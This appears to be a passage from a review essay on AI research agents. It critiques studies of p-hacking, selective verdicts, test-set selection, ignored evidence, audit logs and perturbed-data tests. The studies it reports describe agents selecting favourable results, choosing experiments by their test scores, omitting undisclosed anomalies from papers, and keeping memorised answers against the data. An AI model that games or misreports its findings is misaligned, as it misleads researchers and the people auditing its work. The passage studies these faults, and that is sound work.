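Gunsilius and colleagues rightly conclude that agents' self-corrections offer no statistical guarantee. The corrections are probably still useful as a crude defence against false positives, because correcting for 312 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.00016, which few chance findings would pass. Their main drawbacks are that they discard real effects and that agents apply them inconsistently. The researchers compared 49 datasets that had a real effect and on which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the runs and made no correction in the other nine, and 30 of the 49 findings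 stayed significant. A correction based on how Sol selects this analysis in data with no real effect kept 39. Three of the uncorrected findings had p-values in a range where Sol's corrections had rejected other findings, so whether a real effect survived depended partly on whether Sol happened to make a correction in that run.

### The verdict can change while the estimates stay the same

Even a correct p-value does not determine what a report concludes. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two layers of an analysis. The design layer is the set of choices about samples, measures and models that produce the estimates. The verdict layer is the step from those estimates to a claim such as "the hypothesis is supported".

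The test case comes from a study in which 73 teams of human researchers used the same data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a later analysis found that these estimates were associated with the researchers' own views on immigration. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions, so human analysts with similar results also reach different conclusions.

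Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, for 20 runs each with a neutral prompt. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3, close to the human rate of 8 of 72 teams.

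A second prompt told the agents that they were social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Their average estimates hardly changed, and the supportive verdicts rose only to five for Claude Code and four for Codex, which is within the range expected by chance. Gunsilius and colleagues found something similar when they repeated an earlier study by Jiacheng Miao and colleagues, in which agents took on personas for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction. With the older Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one.

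The newer models could still select analyses by their results. Gunsilius and colleagues also asked Luna to use the same kind of survey data to write a brief for a pro-immigration think tank, leading with the "most compelling finding". Luna tried six outcomes and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate", the opposite of what the client wanted. It had described the search as a breadth check that would not affect its choice of model. In replays, however, Luna chose that analysis 2.42 times as often on favourable data as overall, and the correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. Miao and colleagues' check, which compares a result with those of other agents analysing the same data, found nothing unusual here, as one would expect if agents with different personas all favour the same clear result.

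In the third prompt of their study, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis".

| | Claude Code, neutral prompt | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, neutral prompt | Codex, told to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded "supported" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
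| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 10% with the neutral prompt to 90% with the selective prompt, although its estimates changed too little to be distinguished from chance. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, a typical plan might include the rule that the data support the hypothesis if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. With the selective prompt, more plans had no decision rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one concluded "supported".

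However, missing rules cannot fully explain the increase in supportive verdicts. Only three more plans lacked a rule than with the neutral prompt, but 16 more runs reached a supportive verdict. Since 18 runs were supportive in total, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have been supportive, compared with none of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral prompt. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan also fell from ten to two, so Claude Code was also writing rules and then leaving them out of the conclusion or replacing them with easier ones.

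In one run, for example, the agent chose its rule for declaring support after seeing the results, then declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction. If the estimates were independent, agreement this strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But they came from overlapping samples of the same people and countries, so the 17 estimates after the first added much less information than 17 independent ones would have.

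How badly Claude Code behaved is also debatable, because the prompt told it to select supportive results. The comparison averages every estimate in a run, so it would not show which one the agent chose to emphasise. The two studies may therefore show much the same fault. In both, agents ran many reasonable analyses, and the distortion came from deciding which of them mattered. A replay correction would catch this if the agent based its claim on one p-value, but not if it claimed support from 18 estimates and an improvised rule.

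The 2026 blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* describes the same difficulty from a user's side. Its author had Claude Code reproduce one of their own studies and then extend it with many alternative analyses. Such analyses are now easy to produce, which makes it more pressing to ask, "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?"

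### How much the wording of the request matters

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model, which they do not name, a finished summary of statistical results, so it had no analysis to design, and asked it to say what the results showed. The four summaries they used described a real effect, an apparent effect that disappeared after controlling for response length, a null result from a sample of 120, and a null result from a sample of 24. They ran each summary with each of four prompts 30 times. A second model judged whether each report's conclusion was factually wrong.

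| Results in the summary | Neutral prompt | "Be completely honest" | "Search for significance" | "Be brutally critical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Effect explained by response length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

(The prompt names are shortened paraphrases.) The 100% mostly reflects the model calling an inconclusive result a credible null, not false positives. When told to search for significance in the small sample, the model mostly declined to claim an effect, but 24 cases are too few to tell whether there is one. The clearer failure is in the top row, where a prompt asking for harsh criticism led the model to dismiss a real effect as untrustworthy. A researcher who uses a hostile prompt to guard against unfounded explanations could therefore lose sound findings as well.

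Each row comes from 30 runs on a single summary, so the results show how consistently the model handled that text, but not how it handles such data in general. The summary in the second row already stated that the effect did not survive the control, so the model only had to repeat this. The judge's labels are also inconsistent. The judge was supposed to mark a change as "tone only" if the conclusion was essentially correct, but for the real effect and the critical prompt it marked 97% of conclusions as wrong and 100% of the reports as having changed only in tone.

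*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 working paper by Samuel Asher and colleagues, tested the two coding agents on data from four published political science papers with null or near-null results. The agents analysed the data in 640 sessions, under increasing pressure to find an effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented searching through alternative models as a way to report uncertainty, the agents searched systematically and their estimates became inflated. The inflation was greater where the study design gave the agents more choice in how to analyse the data.

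In the null trials, by contrast, a mild request for a compelling finding was enough to produce false positives most of the time, probably because the agents had more freedom to choose. A published study already specifies what to estimate, whereas the simulated trial offered nine outcomes, two follow-ups and any number of subgroups. Wording may also explain why Sonnet refused to select results on the restaurant data but not in the trial. The phrase "most statistically compelling" in the restaurant prompt sounds like a request for p-hacking, while "compelling, defensible" in the trial prompt sounds like ordinary research. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same agent both wordings on the same data.

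## Research logs compared with the finished report

In the simulated trials of the employment programme, the coding agents ran dozens or hundreds of tests and led each report with one of them. Someone who reads only the report has to rely on the agent's account of how many tests it ran and which results it passed over. The agent's log, which records every step with its code and results, should contain this information. But logs are long, and some faults are much easier to find in them than others.

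### Experiments chosen by their test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write the paper. They looked for four faults:

- choosing benchmarks on which a high score is easy to get
- data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training
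- metric misuse, in which the system reports whichever measure of performance looks best
- post-hoc selection, in which the system tries several methods on the test set and reports the winner

The task was newly invented and could not have appeared in any model's training data. A program receives a row of coloured shapes and must accept or reject it by a hidden rule, such as whether the row has an even number of squares.

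To detect leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a valid method could not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test set, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth because it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own. Some of the finished papers did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. The researchers could spot the fault from the perfect scores because they knew about the flipped labels, but any other reader would have taken the scores for a success.

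Post-hoc selection is built into both systems. Each system rates its finished experiments and carries the best one forward, and the rating step has access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order in training, validation and testing, then reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score. A system that did not use test scores would have made the same choice as before.

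| System and test scores | Chose the best experiment in training and validation | Chose the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

How much this inflates a result depends on the size of the test set. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70%. The best of five independent test scores will exceed 70% by about 1.16 standard errors on average. With 10,000 test questions, that is

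1.16 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points,

and with 200 questions it is about 3.8 points. Readers can't allow for this unless they know how many methods the system tried.

The systems' choice of benchmarks and metrics looked more careless than opportunistic. Agent Laboratory picked the first four of 20 listed datasets in 82% of runs. However, adding each dataset's best existing score to the prompt raised the easiest datasets' share of The AI Scientist v2's choices from 18% to 47%. Neither system seemed to hide an unfavourable metric, though the order of metrics in the prompt affected which ones they reported.

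### The same auditor with and without the log

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an automatic auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each project did. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, paper alone | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
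|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

Accuracy is the share of all 200 projects that the model judged correctly, so guessing would score 50%. For post-hoc selection with the paper alone, the model caught 32% of the faulty projects and cleared 75% of the sound ones, for an accuracy of 53.5%. Adding the logs and code more than doubled the share of faulty projects it caught, but it still missed a third of them.

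The false alarms matter because most papers probably don't have any given fault. With the logs, a warning about leakage multiplies the odds of leakage by 83/22, or about 3.8. If one paper in ten has leakage, a warning raises the odds from 1:9 to about 3.8:9, a probability of about 30%. About seven in ten flagged papers would have no leakage. An editor could use such a tool to decide which logs a person should read, but not to reject papers.

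The result for leakage also exaggerates the advantage of logs. Leakage hardly ever occurred naturally, so the researchers planted it, as they did with metric misuse. They describe altering the code and the logs but not the paper. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no trace of the fault, and nobody could have done better than chance by reading it. For benchmark choice and post-hoc selection, faults the systems seem to have committed unaided, accuracy still rose by 15 and 16.5 points with the logs. The figure for post-hoc selection may be too low, because the prompt printed in the appendix ends with a question about data leakage instead, apparently a copying error.

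Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. This seems right, since the systems produce both anyway. Luo and colleagues concede that auditing these materials cannot find misconduct that never appears in the log.

### Evidence that did not change the answer

Counting the experiments in a log is fairly mechanical, but judging whether the agent took its results seriously is harder. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* by labelling the steps in agents' logs.

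In one of the logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown molecule from its spectra. One of these was a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms in different positions give separate signals, and the size of a signal indicates how many hydrogens produced it. The labelled steps, slightly simplified, were:

1. Hypothesis: the molecule is a certain isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group has two methyl groups at its end, with six hydrogens between them.
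2. Test: the agent simulated the spectrum of this molecule.
3. Evidence: the simulation had a signal from six hydrogens at position 1.46. The real spectrum had one from three hydrogens at 1.43.
4. Judgment: "So this isn't isopropyl ester," the agent wrote.
5. Commitment: two messages later, it wrote that simulations can have errors, listed four features of the spectra that it considered the key evidence, and submitted the isopropyl ester.

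Blaming the instrument is sometimes the right response to a failed prediction, as it was with the purification of chlorine. A simulation could easily be off by 0.03 in the position of a signal. But it gets the number of hydrogens by counting them in the proposed molecule, so it cannot have mistaken three for six. One of the agent's four features also counts against its answer. The agent cited a signal split into four lines, which normally means that the hydrogen has three hydrogens on neighbouring atoms. In an isopropyl group it would have six, and the signal would have seven lines. A report that gave only the molecule and the four features would look convincing to most readers outside chemistry. (The log records what the agent wrote, which need not be what determined its answer, a problem that a later section takes up.)

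Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, including simulating materials, planning chemical syntheses and identifying the ions in a solution. The percentages below come from only 626 logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in these logs and drew arrows between them, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, or from a result to the judgment it informed. The researchers then searched these graphs for patterns.

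| Pattern | How it appears in the graph | All logs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | A result with no arrow to a later judgment or hypothesis | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no arrow to a test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence leads to a changed hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
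| Unrepaired contradiction | Evidence contradicts a hypothesis that the agent neither changes nor replaces | not given | 23% | 24% | 8% |

(The appendix text gives quite different figures for two of the models, but the ones in its table, used here, average out close to the overall rates.)

Each figure is the share of logs in which the pattern occurs at least once, so longer logs have more chances to show it. An agent that collects 22 results and leaves each one unused with a probability of only 5% will leave at least one unused in

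1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%

of its runs. Claude made the most tool calls and performed best, yet it had the highest rate of ignored evidence. The labelling instructions also counted every tool output as evidence, including the confirmation that a file had been saved, which nobody needs to use. This may be why the rate was higher for routine workflows (82%) than for tasks that required the agent to test hypotheses (60%).

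The agents used contradictory evidence to change their output in 26% of all labelled logs, a total that includes logs in which nothing contradicted the agent. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reported that they did so only 26% of the time, which is easy to misread as the rate among logs that contained contradictory evidence. In Claude's logs, revisions after refutation were more common than unrepaired contradictions.

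The labels are also open to doubt because Claude labelled the logs, and some of them were its own. Human experts checked 25 of the logs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and arrows they reviewed. This supports the arrows Claude drew, but ignored evidence and untested claims were identified by missing arrows. Claude was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and it read the logs in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss that the agent used a result much later. In the researchers' example of ignored evidence, the agent obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, and the labels imply that it never used the list. Yet the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list and would concentrate on one type of molecule in it. It used the list badly, but whether it ignored the list is debatable. The log about the ester is therefore better evidence than the overall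 rates, which probably overstate how often agents ignored something important.

### Making the agent record its beliefs

Each model in the study ran inside one of two simple control programs, which passed its requests to the tools and returned the results. The choice of program accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better control programs alone will not fix the reasoning and that developers need to train the models differently. A more elaborate program could still make the reasoning easier to check. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for this purpose.

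Under the protocol, the agent enters every hypothesis in a registry, together with an observation it predicts and the probability that the agent gives it. The agent can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones. Two rules limit what it can do:

- The probability changes only when the agent attaches a piece of evidence. For calculations and analyses, it must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid.
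- The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, but it has to give a reason.

In one entry, the probability of a hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16 after a piece of evidence, so the agent declared the hypothesis refuted. An auditor can use these numbers to work out how strong the agent took the evidence to be. The odds fell from 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54 to 0.16/0.84 ≈ 0.19, so by Bayes's rule the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The auditor can then check whether the agent's calculation justifies that number, which would be hard to do with an ordinary log.

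Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol with GPT-5.5, which is newer than the three models in the larger study. The agent had to find out which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favours for a family of compounds, and why. Without the protocol, an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a belief. This suggests that newer models have the same weakness, but the result comes from three runs, and the comparison is biased towards the protocol. An agent with the registry produces a belief update whenever it files evidence that changes a probability. The planning agent had nowhere to file one, so it may have updated its beliefs without recording it.

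With the protocol, the agent abandoned plausible ideas. It gave a textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 and marked the mechanism refuted. It proposed a refined version at 0.58 and refuted that at 0.18. The registry also shows that in one run GPT-4.1, a much older model, proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

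The agent judges its own evidence, which is the weak point. Every hypothesis that started with a score above 0.7 ended as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these severely enough. Hypotheses that the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, above the threshold for support. The final rules also look somewhat overfitted. One has a default structure, two exceptions for particular kinds of chemistry and an "override" for a few heavy elements, much like Gemini's rule for a random number series, which had a special clause for the fifth number. The agent checked each rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, which is the right test, but Takahara and Mizoguchi do not report how many predictions were correct.

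### Statements with a source that still do not follow

Kosmos, a commercial system for analysing scientific data, links every statement in its reports to the code or publication behind it. In *Announcing Kosmos*, Edison Scientific calls the reports "fully auditable at all times". An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without access to the linked code and publications. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

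| Type of statement | What the scientist had to do | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeat the analysis on the same data | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Find support in published work | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Decide whether it follows from the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

With only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the gap between interpretive statements and the others is still larger than chance would usually produce. When judging interpretations, the scientists had to assume that the results in the report were correct, so a reasonable inference from a faulty analysis would have passed.

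One of the rejected analyses claimed a strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and the scientist who repeated the analysis found nothing significant. Anyone who follows the link to the code might find a mistake like that.

Another interpretation from the same study was rejected even though it didn't rest on such a mistake. Kosmos compared cooled mice with mice that had received the same brain stimulation but were kept warm. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a certain class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos called this a "modest yet coherent shift" and presented it as an adaptation that could protect the membranes in the cold. But the figure for untreated mice, which were also warm, was 30.6%. Cooling can't explain the 0.6-point difference between the two warm groups,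 which is more than half of the 1.0-point difference that Kosmos interpreted as an adaptation. The scientist who rejected the claim also doubted that so small a change would affect the membranes. All of these figures were in the report, so finding the problem didn't require the log.

Mitchener and colleagues blame the low score on a tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also say no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important. At the audited error rate, 15 to 21 of the 75 to 100 claims in a typical report would be wrong, and the links do not show which.

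In an outside check, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) compared three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about radiation with random alternatives. The first hypothesis, which is biologically plausible, was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the protein p53. Across four cell lines, the rank correlation was −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

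A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Four cell lines can be ranked in 4! = 24 orders, and 18 of these (75%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. Two of the 24 give a perfect correlation, so even that result would have a p-value of 2/24 ≈ 0.083. A reader could therefore have worked out from the sample size that this two-sided test could not give a significant result at the 5% level.

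The second hypothesis concerned two genes, and one of them, CDO1, had the most encouraging results. Its activity before radiation correlated at 0.70 with part of the response across 16 breast cancer cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes correlated as strongly. The third hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict the return of prostate cancer. The set ranked patients better than 98% of random sets did, but more than a third of random sets had an effect at least as large.

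Nusrat and Nusrat overstate the evidence when they count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery. They tested it on the same data that Kosmos had used to find it. If Kosmos had picked CDO1 from the literature before looking at the correlations, the result would be impressive. But if it had searched through thousands of genes, dozens would be expected to do as well by chance, since 0.39% of 10,000 genes is 39. Readers should be able to tell from the run's log which of these happened, but they can't tell from one log whether Kosmos would have given a similar explanation for different data.

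## Changing the data to see whether the conclusion follows

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a dataset from human tendon. They had deleted the expected answer, PECAM1, from the data. Claude noticed that the gene was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

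PECAM1 is a standard marker for these cells, so the answer contains no factual error. But Opus gave the same answer when the researchers edited the data to point to a different gene, so readers can't learn anything about the dataset from its answer.

### Evidence preserved, withdrawn and reversed

The question comes from BAISBench, a benchmark for AI systems that analyse biological data. To build it, Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, had GPT-4o turn findings from 41 published studies into 193 multiple-choice questions. The agent gets each question with the study's own data, a table of how active each gene is in each cell. Zhang and Li used 18 of the questions and made three kinds of edit to the data:

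- Evidence preserved: they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the identifiers. The answer should stay the same.
- Evidence withdrawn: they deleted the relevant gene, removed a comparison group or made the groups equal. The agent should change its answer or report that the data cannot decide.
- Evidence reversed: they swapped two genes' values, for example, or moved a gene's activity to another cell type, so that the data supported a different option. The agent should switch to that option.

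An answer that responds in all three ways is evidence-grounded. To establish the right response, the researchers preregistered a statistic for each question and recomputed it on every edited file. For the tendon question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the data support whichever of the four genes scores highest. PECAM1 scores highest in the original file. Its score could not be computed after the researchers deleted it, and PAX7 scored highest after they swapped the two genes' values. They also removed stored summaries and other clues from the files, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name left in a header.

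Six agents attempted this question in a total of 16 runs. The answer was PECAM1 in every run, on both the original and the shuffled data. The table shows the results for the other two versions.

| Agent | Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, but reported that the data could not decide | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
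| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Biomni, a biomedical agent running Sonnet 5 | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, responds to the withdrawal by changing its answer or reporting that the question can't be decided from the data, and changes its answer to match the reversal. Ordinary accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16, and all 3 of those runs are from Haiku.

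### How much of the accuracy came from the data

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% with only the question and some background on the study. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The preserving edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation cannot explain the gap.

If agents that ignore the data do as well as agents that never receive it, a correct answer can multiply the odds that an agent used the data by at most

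1 / 0.83 ≈ 1.2.

Luo, Jia and colleagues had found that scores depended more on the choice of language model than on the design of the system around it, and concluded that stronger models are better at extracting insights from data. These results suggest another explanation, that stronger models remember more biology.

When the evidence was removed, the Claude agents stated in 35% of runs that the data could not determine the answer, and in 84% of those runs they still chose the original answer. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested agents on open research problems, reports similar behaviour. Its researchers read 64 of the agents' logs and found that agents would recognise an unmet requirement but only document it or continue with a weaker solution. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the Claude agents followed it in 61% of runs and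 kept the original answer in 30%.

The 41% figure is somewhat low because it excludes answers reached by elimination. If one option must be right, an agent that measures the three remaining genes, finds that none fits and picks the fourth has made a sound inference from the data. In about a fifth of the correct runs, the agent kept its answer after the withdrawal but followed the reversal, as an agent reasoning by elimination would. Counting these runs as grounded raises the figure to roughly 60%. A stricter test, which requires the agent to state explicitly that the data left after the withdrawal are not enough to settle the question, lowers every agent's score to between 17% and 28%.

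To test whether prior knowledge was interfering, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. This changed the Claude agents' results.

| | Gene names shown | Gene names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
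| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could therefore do the analysis, but they were far more likely to accept its result when they did not know what answer to expect. Hiding the names also removes other cues, but the two GPT models changed in the same way, and prior knowledge is the most plausible cause of the difference.

### What one run cannot show

As the previous section described, auditing a run's log can expose selective reporting, but Zhang and Li argue that no evaluator who sees only one run can certify that its answer was grounded. They prove this by constructing, for any run on the original data, two agents that both produce exactly that log and answer. The first agent would switch its answer if the evidence were reversed, while the second would keep its answer whatever the data showed. An evaluator who sees only the original run has to score them equally, although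 only the first is grounded. Reading the log more carefully does not help, because grounding depends on what the agent would have done with data it never received.

The argument rules out certainty, but a log can still be evidence. The second agent is contrived, and someone who knows how real agents behave can judge which kind is more likely. A log can also show that an answer was not grounded, because if the agent never opened the file, no edit to the file could have affected the answer. The proof therefore applies only to runs in which the agent read something that the edit would change. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) judged written solutions to science problems and found that, depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct came from guessing, trying out options or other invalid shortcuts.

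The same construction also limits tests with edited data, since two agents could respond correctly to all three of Zhang and Li's edits and differ on a fourth. But an agent that answers from memory would very probably fail the reversal, which makes it a severe test in Mayo's sense, unlike a question about the original data. A tester who can change the data can therefore get evidence of whether an agent is reasoning or using memory. Science News quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati as saying that it is generally impossible to tell, which is too pessimistic in this case, though it may be true when the tester has only a single answer.

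### Scores and judges that missed the change

BAISBench scores each answer against a fixed key. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit. After they reversed the evidence, a run that followed the new evidence would outscore a run that didn't in only 11% of comparisons, counting ties as half. A rate of 50% would mean the scoring favored neither kind of run.

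That 11% is less bad than it sounds, because the key still held the old answer and any agent that followed the reversed data was marked wrong. In normal use nobody edits the data, and the key should agree with them, but it doesn't always. Zhang and Li found 22 questions that a single statistic could decide, and had to drop four because the original data did not support the key. One of the four depends on a gene, APOA4, that is not in the files. On such questions the benchmark penalises careful analysis even when the data are unedited.

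The results for model judges are more informative, because these judges read a shortened log of the analysis as well as the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were given the old key and no warning about edits. Opus preferred the run that followed the reversed evidence only 12% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol only 10%. In one run, Sonnet reported that the gene, TMPRSS2, was absent and called its own answer "a low-confidence extrapolation". The Opus judge gave it 6 out of 10.

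Zhang and Li then told the judges to give low scores to answers the agent's own analysis did not support, even when those answers matched the key. This raised the two figures to 83% and 73% and lowered the TMPRSS2 answer's score to 2 out of 10. The judges still gave some answers too much credit after a withdrawal.

Another remedy was to add the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The agents never chose it on the original data, but chose it in 57% of runs after a withdrawal. Credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. As with the random number series, the agents were more willing to say they had no answer when the question allowed it. The option made little difference after a reversal, when the data do support an answer.

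A similar option failed in medicine, so the wording or the setting may matter. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) took 175 diagnostic questions that clinicians considered unanswerable without the accompanying image, and removed the image. GPT-5 still answered 38% correctly, compared with 20% expected by chance. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. The models seem to have treated "Unknown" as one more wrong diagnosis to eliminate.

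Grading against a fixed answer key can also fail to identify an agent that does follow the evidence. Zhang and Li used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 genetics problems whose correct answers are known because the data are simulated. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that the company's best model at the time solved 28.7% of the full set. In one of the four problems, Opus estimated a difference between patients and controls at 1.87, and at −1.87 after the researchers swapped the two groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40. The estimate changed sign as it should have, but both values were too far off to pass, so Opus scored zero both times, the same as an agent that had ignored the swap.

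### Few tasks, and a version that needs no answer key

Eighteen questions are a small sample, and the 95% interval for how often Opus follows a reversal runs from 39% to 80%. The four GeneBench-Pro problems are only illustrative. Haiku had the lowest accuracy of the six agents (87%) and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy (56%), but the apparent tendency for more accurate agents to be less grounded is not statistically significant. The questions also had to be simple enough to answer with one statistic, which may make them easier to answer from memory than most research questions.

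The main finding is less fragile, since every model tested kept much of its credit after the evidence was removed. Gu and colleagues found something similar with medical images. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may simply have been harder to read.

Zhang and Li built and checked each edit by hand. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) propose a test that requires less manual work, for anyone with a dataset and a yes-or-no question. A program shuffles each column separately, which destroys every relationship between the columns. An AI agent then analyses the real data 100 times and the shuffled data 100 times, each time rating the answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Some runs also hide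 the column names or add a leading statement to the question. An affirmative conclusion passes if the average rating on the real data is reliably above 50 and the two sets of ratings overlap by less than 20%.

GPT-5.2-Codex passed both checks on five of 11 published datasets. On another five, its average answer was no, so it had no affirmative conclusion to support. The second check was useful on the remaining dataset, which covers Californian schools. The average rating there was 55.8, a weak yes, but the ratings overlapped by 28% with those for shuffled data, above the 20% limit. That limit is arbitrary, however, and shuffling only removes evidence. The method also needs many runs for each conclusion, as does replaying an agent on subsamples.

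### When prior knowledge should win

An agent that keeps its answer when the data contradict it may be behaving sensibly. In one reversal, Zhang and Li moved the recorded activity of the gene RHO from the rods of the retina to the cones. RHO carries the instructions for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment of rods. Sonnet found the gene far more active in cones but correctly noted a problem with the data, writing that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated". It still answered rods, and said this came from known biology, not the data.

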